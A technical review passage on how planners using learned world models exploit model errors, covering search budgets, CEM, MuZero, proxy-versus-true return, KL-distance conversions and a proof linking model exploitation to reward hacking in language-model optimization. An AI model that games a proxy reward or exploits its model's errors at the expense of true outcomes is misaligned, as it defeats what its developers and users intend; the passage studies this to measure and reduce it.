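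*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) disputes the common view that learned dynamics models fail because of compounding error. In this view, errors compound because each simulated step starts from the previous prediction.

Part of the dispute is about units. The simulation lemma's limit on prediction error grows with the square of the horizon when return is measured in units of reward, but the largest possible return also grows with the horizon. As a share of that return, the original limit is δ(h−1), which grows only linearly. A Stanford problem set scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so its version of the lemma has only one factor of h. To keep the prediction error below 10% of the largest possible return, Lobel and Parr's limit allows a horizon of about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 45 at δ = 0.0025. Cutting the model's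 error to a quarter therefore almost quadruples the horizon, rather than doubling it as it would if the allowed error were fixed in units of reward.

Error that grows linearly with the horizon is about the best any method can achieve when it learns from single steps, according to Jiang, and error often grows faster in popular methods without a dynamics model. So if learned models do worse in practice, accumulated error can't be the whole reason.

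Jiang suggests that the problem comes from the usual training objective. The lemma requires a small total variation distance, but many deep-learning models are trained to predict a single next state and minimize its squared distance from the real one. Suppose a ball bounces left or right with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is halfway between the two, where the ball never goes. Erik Talvitie had earlier found that models trained on raw pixels easily produce such impossible states, and that rapidly growing errors often follow.

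Even a nearly perfect prediction can fail the lemma's condition. If the model and the real environment each allow only one next position, and these positions differ by a millimetre, the total variation distance is 1, its highest possible value. Such a model can still be useful if nearby states have similar values. If a millimetre changes the model's estimate of future return by at most 0.01, the error in the return at a horizon of 100 is at most 99 × 0.01, or about 1. Near the edge of a cliff, this bound may not hold, because a millimetre can change the future return completely.

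Jiang offers this as one possible explanation, relies partly on anecdotes about common practice, and reports no new experiments. The explanation also doesn't weaken the case for shorter horizons. The models in the 2015 experiments were tables of observed frequencies, trained the way the theory recommends, and planning too far ahead still lowered the true return. Jiang mostly considers how well a model evaluates a given policy, and sets aside what happens when a planner searches for the policy that scores highest under the model.

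One of Jiang's examples shows how much that search can matter. An agent chooses left or right H times, and its reward depends only on the last choice, with 1 for left and 0 for right. A flawed model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for choosing right every time. If training compares only predicted and actual rewards, the error stays hidden until the data contain H rights in a row. With random choices, the chance of that is about one in a thousand for 10 steps and one in a billion for 30. Training the model to predict states as well would expose the flaw almost immediately, because its states record past choices and the real ones don't. Without that check, a planner that compares every sequence of choices will choose right every time, which is the one sequence whose reward the model gets wrong.

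## Search budget in planners that use a learned model

In Jiang's example with 30 left-or-right choices, a planner that tried only 1,000 random sequences would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the one whose reward the model gets wrong. A small search can therefore protect a planner from its model's errors, but it can also miss the best plan.

### Random shooting and the cross-entropy method

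The simplest way to search is *random shooting*, which is best-of-n applied to plans instead of answers. The planner draws action sequences at random, simulates each one in the learned model, and chooses the one with the highest predicted return.

Random shooting works badly for long plans. In Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target, a typical plan has 30 two-dimensional moves, or 60 numbers. Even if each number only needed the right sign, a random plan would get all 60 signs right about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

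The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) narrows the search in rounds:

1. Draw a set of action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate each sequence in the model and score the predicted outcome.
3. Keep the few with the best scores, known as the *elites*.
4. Move the distribution to the average of the elites, and set its spread to theirs.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then use the average of the last elites as the plan.

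Searching 9,000 sequences over 30 rounds puts more optimization pressure on the model than sampling 9,000 at random, because each round starts from the best sequences of the previous one.

A planner can carry out its whole plan without making new observations, but more often it carries out the first part, observes the real result and replans from there. Each new plan needs its own search, so replanning adds computation as well as information.

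### Running every candidate in the simulator

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested CEM with two released world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. Both models turn a camera image into a list of numbers and predict how actions will change that list. The planner also receives an image of the goal, and it ranks plans by how close their predicted results are to the goal in these numbers. A smaller predicted distance therefore means a higher proxy return.

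Zhang and Li measured the true result by running the candidate plans in the simulator. They used four tasks with 144 episodes each. In PointMaze, the planner moves a ball through a maze, and in Wall, it guides an agent through a door into another room. The other two tasks were Push-T and a MetaWorld task in which a robot arm reaches past a wall. They compared a small search (5 rounds of 64 sequences) with the search in the released software (30 rounds of 300 sequences) on every task except the MetaWorld one.

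The table shows success rates for JEPA-WM. The last three columns describe the final round of candidates for a single plan.

| Task | Sequences per plan | With replanning | One plan | Any candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 89.6% | 61.8% | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 91.0% | 77.1% | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
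| Push-T | 320 | 36.1% | 12.5% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 68.1% | 67.4% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | 320 | 54.9% | 27.1% | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall | 9,000 | 87.5% | 73.6% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

The larger search helped on all three tasks, and DINO-WM showed the same pattern. On Push-T, the success rate of a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4%, and an additional run with 1,920 sequences had a success rate of 48.6%. These three results show no sign of a turning point, though three budgets could easily miss one.

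The small search failed for different reasons on different tasks. On PointMaze, it usually found a plan that worked, but the model often ranked another plan first. On Push-T, it found a working plan in only about a quarter of episodes.

After the large search, the top-scored candidate did no better than a random one. The score was still useful because it had guided every earlier round. Even with the small search on PointMaze, the success rate of a random candidate rose from about 10% in the first round to 34% in the last. But the score could not identify the best of the remaining candidates. With the large search on PointMaze, at least one candidate succeeded in 91.7% of episodes, which is 16 percentage points higher than the success rate of the top-scored candidate.

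These results measure how well the proxy ranks plans. They don't give the size of the gap between proxy and true return, because a distance between image summaries and a success rate can't be measured in the same unit.

### Why the final candidates are the hardest to rank

Zhang and Li measured ranking by *normalised regret*. Let J be a plan's true cost, which is its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that counts as success. Then

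normalised regret = Σ (J_top − J_best) / Σ (J_mean − J_best),

where J_top is the true cost of the top-scored candidate, J_best is the lowest true cost of any candidate, J_mean is the average, and the sums run over episodes. Always choosing the best candidate gives 0, and choosing at random gives 1 on average. Suppose that five candidates have true costs of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2.0 and 3.0, with an average of 1.5. If the model ranks the second one first, the normalised regret is 0.3/1.0, or 0.3.

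The table gives the results for JEPA-WM with the small search. For the last column, Zhang and Li applied the same distance measure to the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones.

| Task | First CEM round | Last CEM round | Last round, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Push-T | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| MetaWorld | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

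On every task, the model ranked the candidates in the last round less well than those in the first, although the difference on Wall was negligible. Zhang and Li argue that repeated selection leaves candidates that are alike in everything the score measures well, so they differ only in what it measures badly. In the same way, a university that admits only applicants with top exam marks may find that the marks barely predict which of its students will do best. Normalised regret compares each choice only with the others available, so the final candidates can still be much better than the first ones.

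The last column helps locate the error. On PointMaze, using real outcomes removes almost all the regret, so the error comes mainly from the predicted dynamics. On Push-T, it removes very little, so better predictions would hardly help. The distance measure itself is poor at identifying the best final candidate.

Zhang and Li also tried replacing the distance measure on PointMaze with a learned estimate of how many steps apart two states are. On a fixed set of candidates, the learned estimate cut average regret from 2.64 to 1.33. But the planner solved fewer episodes with it. The planner solved 33 of 48 episodes with the original distance measure, 28 when the learned estimate was used only to choose among the final candidates, and 21 when it guided the whole search.

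Part of the reason is that regret on the fixed set included the ball's velocity, whereas success depends only on its position. In most episodes the new score lost, its plan ended closer to the goal when velocity was counted along with position. The new score more accurately predicted something slightly different from success, and giving it more influence over the search did more harm.

### Missed plans and misjudged plans

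A planner may fail because it never tried a good plan or because it rated a bad one better. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguished these cases by using the model to score an action sequence known to reach the goal. If this known solution scored better than every recorded candidate, they called the failure a *search failure*. Otherwise, they called it a *scoring failure*.

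On Push-T, most failures were search failures, even with 9,000 action sequences tried per plan. The model scored the known solution better than the plan the search found in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and in 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. It never did so in the MetaWorld tasks examined. On those tasks, the distance measure separated successes from failures well when applied to real outcomes (0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but barely when applied to predicted outcomes (0.54).

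Quadrupling the search size improved real outcomes only where most failures were search failures, and the improvement was clear only for DINO-WM. A larger search can find plans that the model already scores highly, but it can't raise the model's score for a good plan.

Jia and colleagues explain the difference with a simple error model. Suppose N candidate plans would all do about equally well in reality, and the model's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The chosen plan will then look better than it is by about

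σ√(2 log N).

Going from 320 candidates to 9,000 raises the expected largest model error among them from about 3.4σ to 4.3σ, so the number of candidates matters less than σ. A larger search mostly finds better plans when σ is small compared with the real differences between plans, but mostly finds plans that the model overrates when σ is large. This estimate assumes a fixed set of candidates, whereas CEM shifts each new round towards whatever the model rates highly, so Jia and colleagues treat it as a prediction to test.

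Two of their tests support it. When they stored the Push-T models at lower numerical precision, which increases the models' errors but leaves the task unchanged, most failures became scoring failures. Doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's failures into scoring failures.

Standard accuracy tests may not reveal the errors in a learned model that hurt planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, altered the last layer of a model used to balance a pole on a cart. A CEM planner's reward with the model fell from 176 to 98, although the model's validation accuracy improved slightly.

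### Success rates at several budgets

Measuring how true return depends on search requires varying the search budget while keeping the model fixed. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) does this for 1 to 30 rounds of CEM, with 300 sequences per round. The table shows success rates on Push-T and Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The planner aimed either directly at a distant goal or at a learned intermediate target.

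| CEM rounds | Push-T, final goal | Push-T, learned target | Cube, final goal | Cube, learned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 25.8% | 3.1% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 44.5% | 3.1% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 48.4% | 4.7% | 59.4% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 62.5% |

Changing the planner's target affected success far more than changing its search budget. Success with the learned target rose quickly and then slowly as the search budget grew, while thirty times as much search barely improved success with the distant goal.

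*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) also reports that success kept improving with more CEM samples. Its planner chooses intermediate goals and then searches for actions to reach them.

Other planners need very little search when they act. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a network called RP1 to revise a single plan repeatedly. Success improved up to 8 revisions, and further revisions made no noticeable difference. On Cube, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of episodes with 9 simulated plans per decision, while CEM reached 80.0% with 9,000, using the same kind of learned value function. (Doing nothing at all succeeded in 56%.)

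RP1's plateau does not show that it was safe from model exploitation, because its network had already learned during training to optimize plans against the world model. Much of the optimization pressure therefore came before the first revision. Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures on Cube and found that one world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. They collected the planner's attempts, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with this world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another.

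### Where less search did as well or better

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, asked how far they could cut the search budget without lowering the success rate. For 16 combinations of model and task, they raised the budget step by step until they were 95% confident that the success rate was at most two percentage points below that of the full search. They then compared the reduced and full budgets on 100 new episodes. The reduced budgets averaged 30% of the full ones. The success rate was higher with the reduced budget in eight combinations, equal in four and lower in four.

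All five models did better on Cube with the smaller search, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference was larger for a model called INTACT on Reacher, a task where a jointed arm moves to a target position. INTACT succeeded in all 100 episodes with 300 sequences per plan, but in only 85 with 9,000.

INTACT starts its search from actions that a trained policy suggests. A plausible explanation, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that a short search stays close to those suggestions, whereas a long one moves away from them to plans that the model scores too highly. On Push-T, search raised the same model's success rate from 83%, when it simply followed the policy, to 96% with either 2,400 or 9,000 sequences.

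They tried more budgets for a model called PRISM on Cube, each on the same 100 episodes.

| Sequences per plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83% |
| 600 | 92% |
| 1,200 | 89% |
| 2,400 | 91% |
| 9,000 | 85% |

This resembles the rise and fall of gold scores in language-model experiments, but the evidence for a fall here is weak. Ten episodes succeeded with 2,400 sequences and failed with 9,000, while four did the reverse. If the two budgets were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

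### One decision with more refinement

In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) varied the planning effort for a single decision and kept everything before that decision the same. The planner was a small network that repeatedly revised a plan to reduce the predicted distance from the goal, then returned the version with the lowest predicted distance.

Chen tested a planner on eight Push-T scenes with two dynamics models each, for a total of 16 cases. In every case, Chen replayed the same first ten commands, then allowed the planner 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next plan. All later plans had 8 updates. The planner solved 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12. No case that failed with fewer updates was solved with more.

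Both losses came from the same scene.

| Dynamics model | Updates | Predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 4 | 19.7 | Success |
| Official | 8 or 12 | 10.3 | Failure |
| Retrained | 4 or 8 | 21.7 | Success |
| Retrained | 12 | 7.5 | Failure |

With both models, further refinement cut the predicted cost by roughly half or more, and the task then failed. Overoptimization would be expected to produce this pattern, but the cause could be something else. Chen lists errors in the dynamics model, a poor distance measure and unfamiliar actions as possible causes. The later decisions may also have contributed to the failure, since each started from a different situation.

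The experiment shows that more refinement can turn a success into a failure, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens. If one of eight scenes is affected, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.3% to 53%. The planner was also fairly weak. It solved 8 of 16 other scenes, while a released planner called LePlanner solved all 16 in about a tenth of the planning time.

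### Depth and simulations in MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, Go, chess and shogi, searches a tree of moves instead of comparing a list of complete plans. Its model predicts rewards, future returns and promising moves. Each simulation follows the tree to an unexplored move and adds one node, so the search budget is the number of simulations. A learned policy, called the *prior*, steers the search towards moves that have worked before.

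In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) varied the depth of the search tree and the number of simulations across eight tasks. Looking just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in 9×9 Go. Planning helped mainly during training, where search produced better data and better targets for the policy to learn from. More search after training usually added little.

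Hamrick and colleagues varied the search depth and number of simulations used in training, so each setting also produced a different model and policy. The curves for depth and simulations therefore don't measure the effect of optimization pressure on a fixed model. A shallow search might have done well partly because the agent learned to predict future returns accurately enough to make a deeper search unnecessary.

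Two other studies varied the number of simulations after training. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, search consistently improved on the policy alone in Ms. Pacman. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), search with enough simulations beat the policy alone in two simple control tasks, but in the Atari game Breakout, more simulations raised the score without ever bringing it above that of the policy alone.

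The second study also removed the prior's guidance, so the search treated all moves alike. On a pole-balancing task, planning with the learned model then did far worse than planning with the true one, even with many simulations. The prior may therefore protect the agent from the model's errors as well as save time, because it keeps the search among moves covered in the model's training.

### How replanning hides errors

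Replanning can keep a task on course even if the model is wrong at every step. Suppose a robot has six moves to cover 60 cm and must stop within 5 cm of its goal, but each move takes it only 80% as far as its model predicts. If it plans once, it aims for 10 cm per move and stops 12 cm short. If it replans after every move and spreads the remaining distance over the remaining moves, it stops about 3 cm short and succeeds. The model is equally inaccurate in both cases, and for every plan it predicted that the robot would arrive exactly at the goal.

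A success rate measured with replanning can hide both a large gap between proxy and true return and the effect of the search budget. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM with replanning succeeded in about 90% of episodes with either a small or a large search budget. Without replanning, it succeeded in 61.8% of episodes with the small budget and 77.1% with the large one.

Some of the benefit of replanning comes from searching more often. On PointMaze, replanning with the small search used at most 1,920 sequences per episode and still beat a single plan based on 9,000, so the new observations must have helped. On Push-T, Zhang and Li gave a single plan the same 1,920 sequences, and it succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning, so extra search could explain the whole gain from replanning on that task at the small budget.

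Replanning also can't correct every mistake. Chen's planner replanned every five commands and had up to 40 commands left after the altered decision, but it did not recover in the scene where extra refinement had led to failure. Recovery is even less likely after a mistake such as dropping a glass.

Zhang and Li recommend reporting success without replanning, along with a direct measure of how well the model ranks plans. Measuring the ranking requires running many plans from exactly the same starting state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot.

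## Whether one measure and one curve fit both settings

Most of the search experiments compare only a few budgets, and many record whether a task succeeded, not how far a plan fell short of its prediction. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, came closer to a curve like those for reward models. They studied a planner that guides a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The planner starts from random plans and revises them in up to 90 gradient steps, each adjusting the actions to reduce the predicted distance from a subgoal. At 720 saved states, they ran plans from four stages of this process in the simulator and measured the actual distance from the subgoal in the same units as the prediction.

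| Gradient steps | Actual distance from the subgoal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Almost all the real improvement came in the first 10 steps. Over the next 90 steps, the gap between actual and predicted distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7. By subtraction, the predicted distance fell by 10.0 in that period and the actual distance by only 1.9. True return levelled off and may have begun to fall, but four measurements are too few to be sure.

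### The cases side by side

| Study | Proxy | Source of truth | Axis | True return | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model | Gold reward model | d | Rises, then falls | Fitted formulas |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Reward model | Gold reward model | KL distance and amount of data | Ceiling rises with d until the data limit it | Bound, with a fit to peak scores |
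| Rafailov and colleagues | Policy's implicit reward | GPT-4 as judge | KL distance | Rises, then falls | Fitted formula |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Verifier | Correct answers | Number of samples | Rises, then falls | Measured curve |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Altered reward function | Exact true reward | Lack of randomness in the policy | Falls in about a fifth of cases | Measured curves |
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Learned game | Real game | Temperature, which is not a measure of pressure | Highest at an intermediate temperature | Single comparison at each setting |
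| Janner and colleagues | Learned dynamics model | Physics simulator | KL distance per action | Shortfall at most proportional to d, for an accurate model | Bound |
| Jiang and colleagues | Dynamics model from few samples | Known environment | Planner's discount | Rises, then falls | Measured curve and a bound |
| Zhang and Li | Predicted distance from the goal | Physics simulator | Search budget | Higher with the larger budget | Comparison of budgets |
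| Liu and colleagues | Predicted distance from a subgoal | Physics simulator | Gradient steps | Rises, then levels off | Four measurements |

Curves that rise and then fall appear with both learned rewards and learned dynamics, but this is weak evidence for a common law because many formulas produce that shape. The axes also differ so much that comparing the positions of two turning points requires a conversion.

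### KL distance for planners

For language models, results plotted against KL distance form regular curves within one optimization method, but using KL distance to compare different methods is misleading. None of the planning studies in the table plots its results against KL distance. The conversions below are derived, not measured.

Random shooting is best-of-n over action sequences, so its KL distance from the distribution that proposes the sequences is log n − (n−1)/n. Choosing from 64 candidates gives a distance of 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats per decision, or a d of 1.8. Choosing from 9,000 gives 8.1 nats. The formula is only an upper bound for a language model's answers, but it is exact for plans with continuous actions and no tied scores.

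The figure of 3.17 nats applies to the whole plan. If the planner carries out only the first action and then searches again, the KL distance for that action is at most 3.17 nats, because ignoring the rest of the plan cannot make the optimized choices easier to distinguish from the original ones.

The cross-entropy method breaks the formula, because it refits its sampling distribution after every round. One can instead compare the final distribution with the original one. If both are normal, each number in the plan contributes

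log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + m²)/(2σ₀²) − ½,

where σ₀ and σ are the original and final standard deviations and m is how far the mean has moved. A Push-T plan has 60 numbers. If each mean moves by one original standard deviation and each spread shrinks to a tenth, the total is about 138 nats. Random shooting with 9,000 candidates costs 8.1.

Much of this distance is unrelated to the plan that the agent carries out. If the spreads shrink to a hundredth instead of a tenth, the KL distance doubles to about 276 nats, but the mean, which the planner executes, stays the same. (Zhang and Li point out that the planner never scores this mean.) KL distance is therefore even less suitable for comparing the cross-entropy method with random shooting than for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n.

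### Adding KL over steps

Suppose that an optimized policy π and its starting policy π₀ act in the same environment. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. In the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, the transition probabilities cancel, leaving

log( P(run)/P₀(run) ) = Σ log( π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ) ).

Averaging over runs of the optimized policy shows that the KL distances of the individual steps add up. With k nats at each of H steps, the total is Hk and

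d = √(Hk).

A language model's KL distance per answer works in the same way. An answer of 100 words at 0.1 nats per word is 10 nats from the starting policy, so d is 3.2.

Two methods can reach the same KL distance with very different amounts of computation. A planner that chooses from 64 candidate plans, and carries out each chosen plan in full before searching again, reaches 31.7 nats after ten decisions and 640 simulated plans. Choosing the best of n complete runs would require about 170 trillion runs to reach the same distance.

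This rule differs from Gao and colleagues' assumption that d, rather than KL, adds up over repeated rounds of training. Four rounds with a d of 2 each give a total d of 8, while four steps with a d of 2 each give a total of 4. The totals differ because successive rounds keep changing the same choices, whereas each step involves a new choice. Moving the mean of a normal distribution twice as far quadruples the KL distance, but moving the means of two independent normal distributions by the original distance each only doubles it.

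### One bound, several exponents

The conversion shows why an exponent on one axis says little about an exponent on another. From d = √(Hk), the number of steps is H = d²/k. If the KL per step is constant, a gap of order H² is therefore of order d⁴. (With discounted rewards, one can discount the KL of later steps in the same way. The total is then hk, where h is the effective horizon.)

The horizon bounds give a different power of d depending on what varies and on the units of return.

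| Limit on the gap | What varies | Order in d |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma, in units of reward | Horizon | d⁴ |
| Simulation lemma, as a share of the largest possible return | Horizon | d² |
| Policy-change term in the bound of Janner and colleagues | KL per step | d |

The middle row's resemblance to the best-of-n formula for gold scores, d(α − βd), could easily mislead someone looking for a common law. The harmful term is proportional to d² in both, but only if the return is divided by its maximum rather than left in its original units. The middle row also describes a worst case for a learned dynamics model, while the best-of-n formula describes average scores from reward models.

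### Planning depth changes the task

Even after conversion, planning depth is a poor measure of pressure. A deeper planner takes more rewards into account, so true return can rise with depth even if the planner optimizes no harder. The depth at which true return peaks therefore depends on this benefit as well as on the harm from a wider choice of policies and less reliable predictions.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) directly measures the gap at three depths for several planners that guide a simulated robot to a goal.

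| Steps in the plan | Predicted minus received return |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

Tripling the depth raised the gap by about 17%, whereas quadratic growth would have multiplied it by nine. This doesn't contradict the horizon bounds, which only cap the gap. The planners also added an estimate of all later rewards at the end of each plan, so even the 10-step planner had a long effective horizon. The researchers had trained this estimate to be biased upward, and they attribute the optimism to it.

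Two other features make the slope hard to interpret. The 10-step figures come from a different set of world models than the others. The received return also includes the benefit of later replanning, so it isn't the return of the plan whose value the model predicted. The paper found no evidence that its main gradient-based planner exploited the model more than planners that only sampled.

### A search budget depends on its starting point

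Language models and planners can both choose from n candidates, but the effect of n depends on where the candidates come from, which complicates using it as a common axis. Liu and colleagues showed this dependence by giving the same frozen world model eight plans from each of three sources, at the same 300 states. The sources were gradient search, recorded movements that began in similar states, and a network trained to propose actions for the current goal.

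| Source of the eight plans | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | How often the model chose the best plan | Actual distance after the chosen plan | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Trained proposer | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Random guessing would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. In every row, choosing from eight plans produces the same divergence from the source, 1.2 nats. But the plans from gradient search had already gone through up to 90 rounds of optimization against the same model, and n = 8 does not include those rounds.

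The recorded movements were the easiest to rank but gave the worst result. They suited the robot's starting position but not its goal, so few were worth choosing. Zhang and Li found that the source of the sequences mattered even more on their MetaWorld task. The model chose well from simple hand-built sequences, with a normalised regret of 0.25, but did worse than random on recorded ones (1.99). In 26% of episodes, at least one recorded sequence succeeded, but the model never ranked a successful one first.

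Counting simulated plans is also misleading when planners use them differently. In Chen's test on 16 Push-T scenes, a version of the cross-entropy method simulated 73,177 plans and solved 2 scenes. A gradient-based planner solved 7 with 4,318 plans, but it also computed 4,064 gradients. LePlanner, a trained planner, solved all 16 with 216 plans because most of its optimization happened during training.

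A gradient step can exploit a kind of error that barely affects a choice between fixed plans. Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, so following the gradient both lowers the true cost and raises the optimism. For example, an error of 0.01 · sin(1000a), where a is an action, never changes a plan's score by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, so it can dominate the direction of an update.

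With the same budget, three runs of the gradient planner with different random seeds solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the same 50 maze tasks. Three more runs with five times as many starting plans at the lowest level averaged 70%, compared with 72% for the first three. The success rate also reveals little about which plan the search chose. Li and colleagues, who looked for the smallest sufficient search, found that reduced and full searches could perform similarly while choosing different actions.

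### True return against predicted return

The optimizer directly increases predicted return in both settings, so one can plot true return against predicted return for a language model or a planner. If the two share a unit, a diagonal line marks perfect prediction, and the gap is the curve's vertical distance below that line. A turning point appears as a peak. For the gradient planner of Liu and colleagues, true return rose by only 0.19 for each unit of predicted improvement over the full 90 steps.

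The fitted formulas keep their shape on this axis if predicted return P is proportional to d. With P = cd, the best-of-n formula becomes

R = (α/c)P − (β/c²)P²,

and the reinforcement-learning formula becomes

R = (P/c)(α − β log(P/c)).

A researcher could test both formulas on a planner without knowing its KL distance. The conversion is only approximate, because proxy scores under best-of-n were not quite proportional to d in Gao and colleagues' results.

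Predicted return has a drawback that KL distance lacks, because the error under study is part of the axis. Let true return and the model's error be independent normal variables, and let true return have variance 1. Choosing from 64 candidates gives these averages:

| Variance of the error | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

The search optimizes equally hard in both rows, but the worse model appears further to the right on the plot. At a predicted return of 3.3, the true return with the worse model would be only 0.8. Comparing the models at equal predicted return therefore shows how far to trust a given prediction, while comparing them at equal n shows what the same search achieves with each model.

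The axis also stops working when the proxy reaches its maximum. In the learned version of Doom, no controller can score above 2,100, however long it trains. When the score is a distance between image summaries, its unit depends on the model, so Chen compares scores only within the same world model.

Predicted return is the most useful of the four axes for comparing the two settings, provided that the studies also report how much search produced it. KL distance is better for predicting the effect of further optimization of the same kind.

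### An exact formula for selection, but no common fit

A limited literature search found no study that fits the 2022 formulas to the predicted and real returns of a learned dynamics model. The data of Liu and colleagues show why a rough resemblance would not be enough. A parabola can pass exactly through their improvements at 0, 10 and 90 steps, and can then be checked against the measured improvement of 2.5 at 30 steps. It predicts 5.3 if d is proportional to the number of steps, and 2.9 if d grows with the square root of that number. How well the parabola fits thus depends on how KL distance changes with the number of steps, which nobody has measured for this planner.

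When the source of candidates is fixed, the exact formula that Gui and colleagues use for best-of-n covers both settings. In it, the expected true return depends only on n and on Q, the average true return at each rank in the proxy's ordering. The derivation doesn't require the candidates to be text, so they can also be plans. The ceiling on true return applies to both settings too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* traces its √KL form to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis. If the true returns of random plans are normal with standard deviation σ, choosing from 64 of them can raise true return by at most σ√(2 × 3.17), or about 2.5σ.

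These results don't imply a common curve, because Q can differ between tasks. For example, if one random plan in 1,000 succeeds at a planning task and the model recognizes success perfectly, picking the best of n random plans gives a success rate of 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | d | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 63% |

Over this range, success rises at an increasing rate with d, whereas the slope of both fitted formulas decreases from the start. Errors in the dynamics can't explain the difference, since this model has none. A language model would show the same curve on a problem it rarely solves. The shape of the initial rise therefore depends on how common good candidates are, not on whether the proxy is a reward model or a dynamics model.

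El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the frequency of extreme errors can determine whether the true score keeps rising or drops. No one has established that extreme errors are similarly common in reward models and dynamics models, so there is little reason to expect the same downturn in both.

### Both failures as reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, defines both reward hacking and model exploitation as a *value inversion*. It builds on earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, in which two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Model exploitation is the same reversal, except that the reward stays the same and the dynamics differ.

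Every turning point contains such a reversal, because true return falls while predicted return rises, so the proxy ranks the later policy above a better earlier one. A widening gap with no downturn need not contain a reversal, because the proxy may overstate every improvement and still rank all policies correctly. A reversal between two bad policies need not cause a turning point, since an optimizer may never come near them.

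The paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. Take the navigation app that wrongly predicts a fast trip along a mountain track. One can correct its forecasts and get the same wrong choice by changing the reward so that it pays for driving on the track. In general, let η and η′ be how often two policies visit each state and action in the real environment, with later visits discounted. If the policy with frequencies η is really better but the model prefers the one with η′, the new reward function is

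R′ = η′ − η.

R′ gives positive reward for whatever the wrongly preferred policy does more often than the other policy and negative reward for whatever it does less often. The wrongly preferred policy therefore has a higher return under R′, by the sum of the squared differences in visit frequency, which is always positive.

This margin doesn't depend on the returns that the faulty model predicted. The rewriting preserves the reversed order of one pair of policies, but not the size of the gap or how it grows. The proof therefore doesn't justify using a curve fitted to reward hacking for model exploitation.

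Reward hacking can occur even where model exploitation is impossible. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the true reward is 1 for each press of the left button while the proxy reward is 1 for each press of the right one. Optimizing the proxy gives the worst possible true return. But if the reward is correct, errors in predicting what happens after a press can't change the return, because it depends only on which buttons the policy presses.

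The asymmetry arises because doubling every reward doubles the return, while changing the dynamics has no such simple effect. For the robot that earns 1 per step until it breaks down, with an effective horizon of 100, cutting the risk of breakdown from 1% to 0.5% per step raises the return from 50 to 67. Cutting it by another half point, to zero, raises the return to 100. Probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1, whereas a reward can take any value.

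One theorem in the paper still covers both failures. If some small change to a policy raises the true return and lowers the predicted one, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Avoiding such pairs requires both returns to improve in the same directions everywhere, and then they rank all policies identically. So whenever small changes to a policy are possible, a proxy that ranks any policy above another must either rank them all correctly or get some pairs wrong.

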